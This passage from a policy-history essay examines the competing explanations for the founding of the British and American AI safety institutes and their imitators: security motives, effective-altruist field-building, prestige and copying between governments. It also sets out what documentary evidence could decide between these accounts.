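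If these motives dominated, we would expect governments to staff the institutes with security officials, keep results secret, examine foreign rivals' models and share little with other countries. Much of this happened, especially in the United States. The shift began before Trump returned to office. TIME reported that in October 2024 the Biden administration instructed US AISI to test new frontier models and work with the NSA on classified evaluations. Under Trump, CAISI published reports on Chinese models, the NSA took over the main decisions on cyber capabilities, and the White House asked companies to make even the British wait.

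The founding decisions of 2023 fit the national-advantage account less well. A president mainly concerned with national advantage would be unlikely to have left the work to a measurement agency with no intelligence role, and $10 million is very little for a security priority. Both governments also promised to share results with other countries. In Britain, ministers turned the taskforce away from building the country's own large models, the more obvious route to an advantage.

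A supporter of the security explanation could reply that intelligence agencies did their own secret work and the institutes were the public part of the effort. This is possible, but outsiders can't check it. A simpler reply is that a country can want protection from AI without seeking an advantage from it. Singapore has no leading developer to promote, but criminals could use a model developed elsewhere to attack its banks and hospitals.

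### A community worried about catastrophe supplied the ideas and people

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some of its members concluded that advanced AI could kill many people or even everyone, and that few others were working on the problem. They and researchers who had reached similar conclusions spent years funding studies, training students and finding them jobs.

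The effective altruism movement was open about trying to build the field of AI safety. *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes efforts aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". Members call this field-building. A charity might pay for a student's course, introduce her to a laboratory and later support her research. When a government suddenly needs someone who has spent five years thinking about dangerous models, she is one of the few candidates.

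Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, studied the result as sociologists study any group of experts. They describe an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The community sustained itself through online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. Its members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community continued to influence public debate.

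Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's bad habits by building their own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. The danger for an institute is that most of its experts have read the same papers and overlook the same things.

#### What reporters found in 2023

The journalistic non-profit The Citizens examined the members of Britain's taskforce shortly before Bletchley. The Citizens (2023) concluded that the group was "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which published the investigation, gave these examples:

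- Matt Clifford, vice chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included Demis Hassabis.
- Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.
- David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had helped that institute obtain $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism.
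- Paul Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, where he then worked.

These links are real, but Byline Times treats financial ties and beliefs about AI risk as the same kind of link. Money from Google might make a researcher gentler with Google, while a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make him want to stop Google from releasing a model. A grant to a large university institute is also weak evidence about the views of one of its professors. The science department unhelpfully did not answer Byline Times' questions about how it handled conflicts of interest, some of which a published list of interests would have settled.

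Similar disputes followed in Washington. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* repeated a report of a staff revolt at NIST involving "a leading AI doomer". David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI in 2025, attacked the movement's donors as part of a "doomer industrial complex". Open Philanthropy answered in Fortune (2025) that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks.

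The best-documented American case concerns White House staffing, not the founding of US AISI. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used released government papers to show how Ben Buchanan joined Biden's staff from a Georgetown University research centre. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The university kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan said he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and his senior staff. According to the article, though, donors often support people who already agree with them.

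#### How much this explains

The community's influence is a good explanation for the subjects the institutes chose. The British institute started with biological weapons, models that escape control and ways round safeguards, as people from this community would. An official worried about AI in general might have started with biased hiring software or faked videos. The community's influence also explains some of the appointments. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI for the institute in October 2023 (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*), which suggests that conviction mattered more to her than money.

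This account explains much less about countries where the community had fewer people in office. Japan's institute, for example, counts fairness and privacy as part of safety. Even in Britain, a few advisers could not have created a £100 million organisation without ministers who wanted one.

A simple defence of the hiring is that a government agency set up to monitor volcanoes would hire volcanologists, and this would not be considered infiltration. Critics can answer that other experts were available, since specialists in discrimination and workers' rights also knew a lot about AI. Computer Weekly reported that speakers at a Royal Society event before Bletchley complained that existential risk was taking attention away from harms already happening. The choice of experts determined which dangers the state would learn about first, and the public had little say in it.

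### Governments wanted standing and copied each other

In June 2023, before Britain had an institute, Sunak told a technology conference that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". According to Heale in the *Spectator*, some people in his office thought technology could bring him political wins. Although Britain could not build the most powerful models, it could host the meeting about them. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* notes that Sunak emphasised existential risk while keeping regulation light, which would let him lead abroad without upsetting companies at home.

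Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that, two weeks before the summit, Britain was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". A version of the phrase entered the Bletchley Declaration. The 28 countries' signatures therefore show what Britain could persuade others to accept, not that each government had separately reached the same view.

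Sociologists have an explanation for what happened next. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field grow alike even when that doesn't make them better at their work. They described three causes:

- **Pressure:** an organisation adopts a form that the law, or someone it depends on, expects of it.
- **Uncertainty:** people who don't know what will work copy somebody who appears successful.
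- **Shared professions:** people with the same training move between organisations and take their habits with them.

All three could apply here. A country without an institute had nobody obvious to send to the Network. Nobody knew how to govern frontier AI, and Britain offered a working example. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute was already discussing it as a model for other jurisdictions. Staff from the British institute later helped to start the Australian one. The UK AI Security Institute was the first such body, and by November 2024, a year later, it counted ten.

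If imitation was important, the bodies should have similar names and appear around international meetings. They should also vary in what they can do, because copying a name costs much less than hiring a hundred engineers. That is close to what happened. Singapore gave the new title to a centre it already had, South Korea and Canada both opened theirs in the month the Network first met, and India announced an institute long before formally setting one up.

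Imitation can't explain the first institute in the same way, since it had no foreign model, but the British did borrow the design of their taskforce from the unit that had bought Covid vaccines. James Phillips, whom Heale quotes, pointed out that the comparison was weak because everyone agreed that the vaccine unit should deliver a vaccine, while governments did not agree that AI was a serious risk.

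Prestige also seems insufficient to explain what Britain spent. A summit and a small office would have brought most of the publicity. Spending on computers and specialists makes more sense if somebody wanted the results, although the results brought prestige too. CEPA, a think tank, describes the British institute as respected in both Washington and Brussels, and says its partnership with the Americans is built on the two countries' membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Copying can also be sensible, since shared tests save work and give comparable scores.

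### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations depend on each other. A government may lack knowledge about many technologies without founding an institute for each, so somebody had to persuade ministers that this gap was urgent. The community worried about catastrophe did some of that persuading. Jess Whittlestone, for example, wrote her 2021 paper about governments' lack of information while working at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In August 2023 she co-wrote *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for British policymakers (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023). According to TIME, she is also sceptical of companies' promises about the benefits of AI, so her concern about extreme risks didn't make her an ally of the industry.

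Jack Clark, her co-author in 2021, worked at Anthropic. A critic could read their paper as a company's attempt to shape policy, while a supporter could read it as a warning from someone who knew how little officials could see of AI development. Both could be partly right, since people who sincerely fear an accident can also prefer rules that suit their employer.

Companies may likewise want both to escape a race and to avoid a strict law, but these aims conflict if voluntary promises fail to stop competitors from cutting their tests. A company that cares most about escaping the race should then accept an outside enforcer, while one that cares most about its freedom should defend the voluntary system. A sincere wish to escape the race also conflicts with a wish to keep newcomers out, because escaping the race requires tests that every competitor can afford, while keeping newcomers out works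 better with tests that only the largest companies can afford.

A government's reason for creating an institute also affects how it treats what it learns. If ministers mainly wanted to be better informed, bad news about a leading developer is useful to them, but it is embarrassing if they wanted to attract that developer's investment. Their motives also affect whether they share results with allies, since sharing improves a country's diplomatic standing but gives up the advantage of keeping the results to itself.

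The explanations also apply to different bodies. A race between companies could account for the Forum but not for India's institute. Anyone who proposes a single cause for all the bodies has to explain why companies and governments with different interests had the same motive.

### What evidence would tell them apart

Founders' statements from 2023 are of limited use in choosing between these accounts, because founders could have spoken about safety under nearly any of them. Internal papers written before the announcements would be much more informative.

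The four companies' drafts and emails from the first half of 2023 would be the most useful documents for explaining why the Forum was created. If safety researchers had proposed shared tests before the White House asked for a forum, the race between companies would look more important. The wish to forestall regulation would look more important if policy staff wrote the first draft and discussed which bills the Forum might delay. Lawyers' comments might show whether the founders considered inspections and penalties, and whether they rejected these measures because of competition law or because nobody wanted them.

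The key period in Britain is April to September 2023, when the taskforce shifted from building British models towards testing other people's. Someone must have written an options paper. If it compared an institute with a regulator and advised against the regulator because companies would object, that would be strong evidence of industry influence. A conclusion that officials knew too little to design a regulator would support Whittlestone and Clark's account. The minutes of Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives and the exact terms of their promise would also help decide between the accounts.

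Matt Clifford is an obvious person to ask, since he writes on his website that he led the design of the taskforce and the preparations and negotiations for Bletchley. He could explain who suggested the focus on catastrophic risks, what other designs he considered and what the companies asked for. Historians should treat his memories with some care, as they would anyone's, because founders tend to remember their better reasons. Better evidence comes from admissions that don't flatter the speaker, such as British officials' private concession that they had been wrong to ask for the weights.

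Freedom of information requests could show who recommended each early US AISI appointee and who paid that person beforehand, as they did for Biden's White House staff. Cabinet papers from Seoul, Ottawa or Canberra would be a good test of whether those governments were copying others. A list of models the country needed to examine would suggest a need for knowledge, while a paper consisting mainly of warnings that the country would be the only one at the next summit without an institute would suggest copying.
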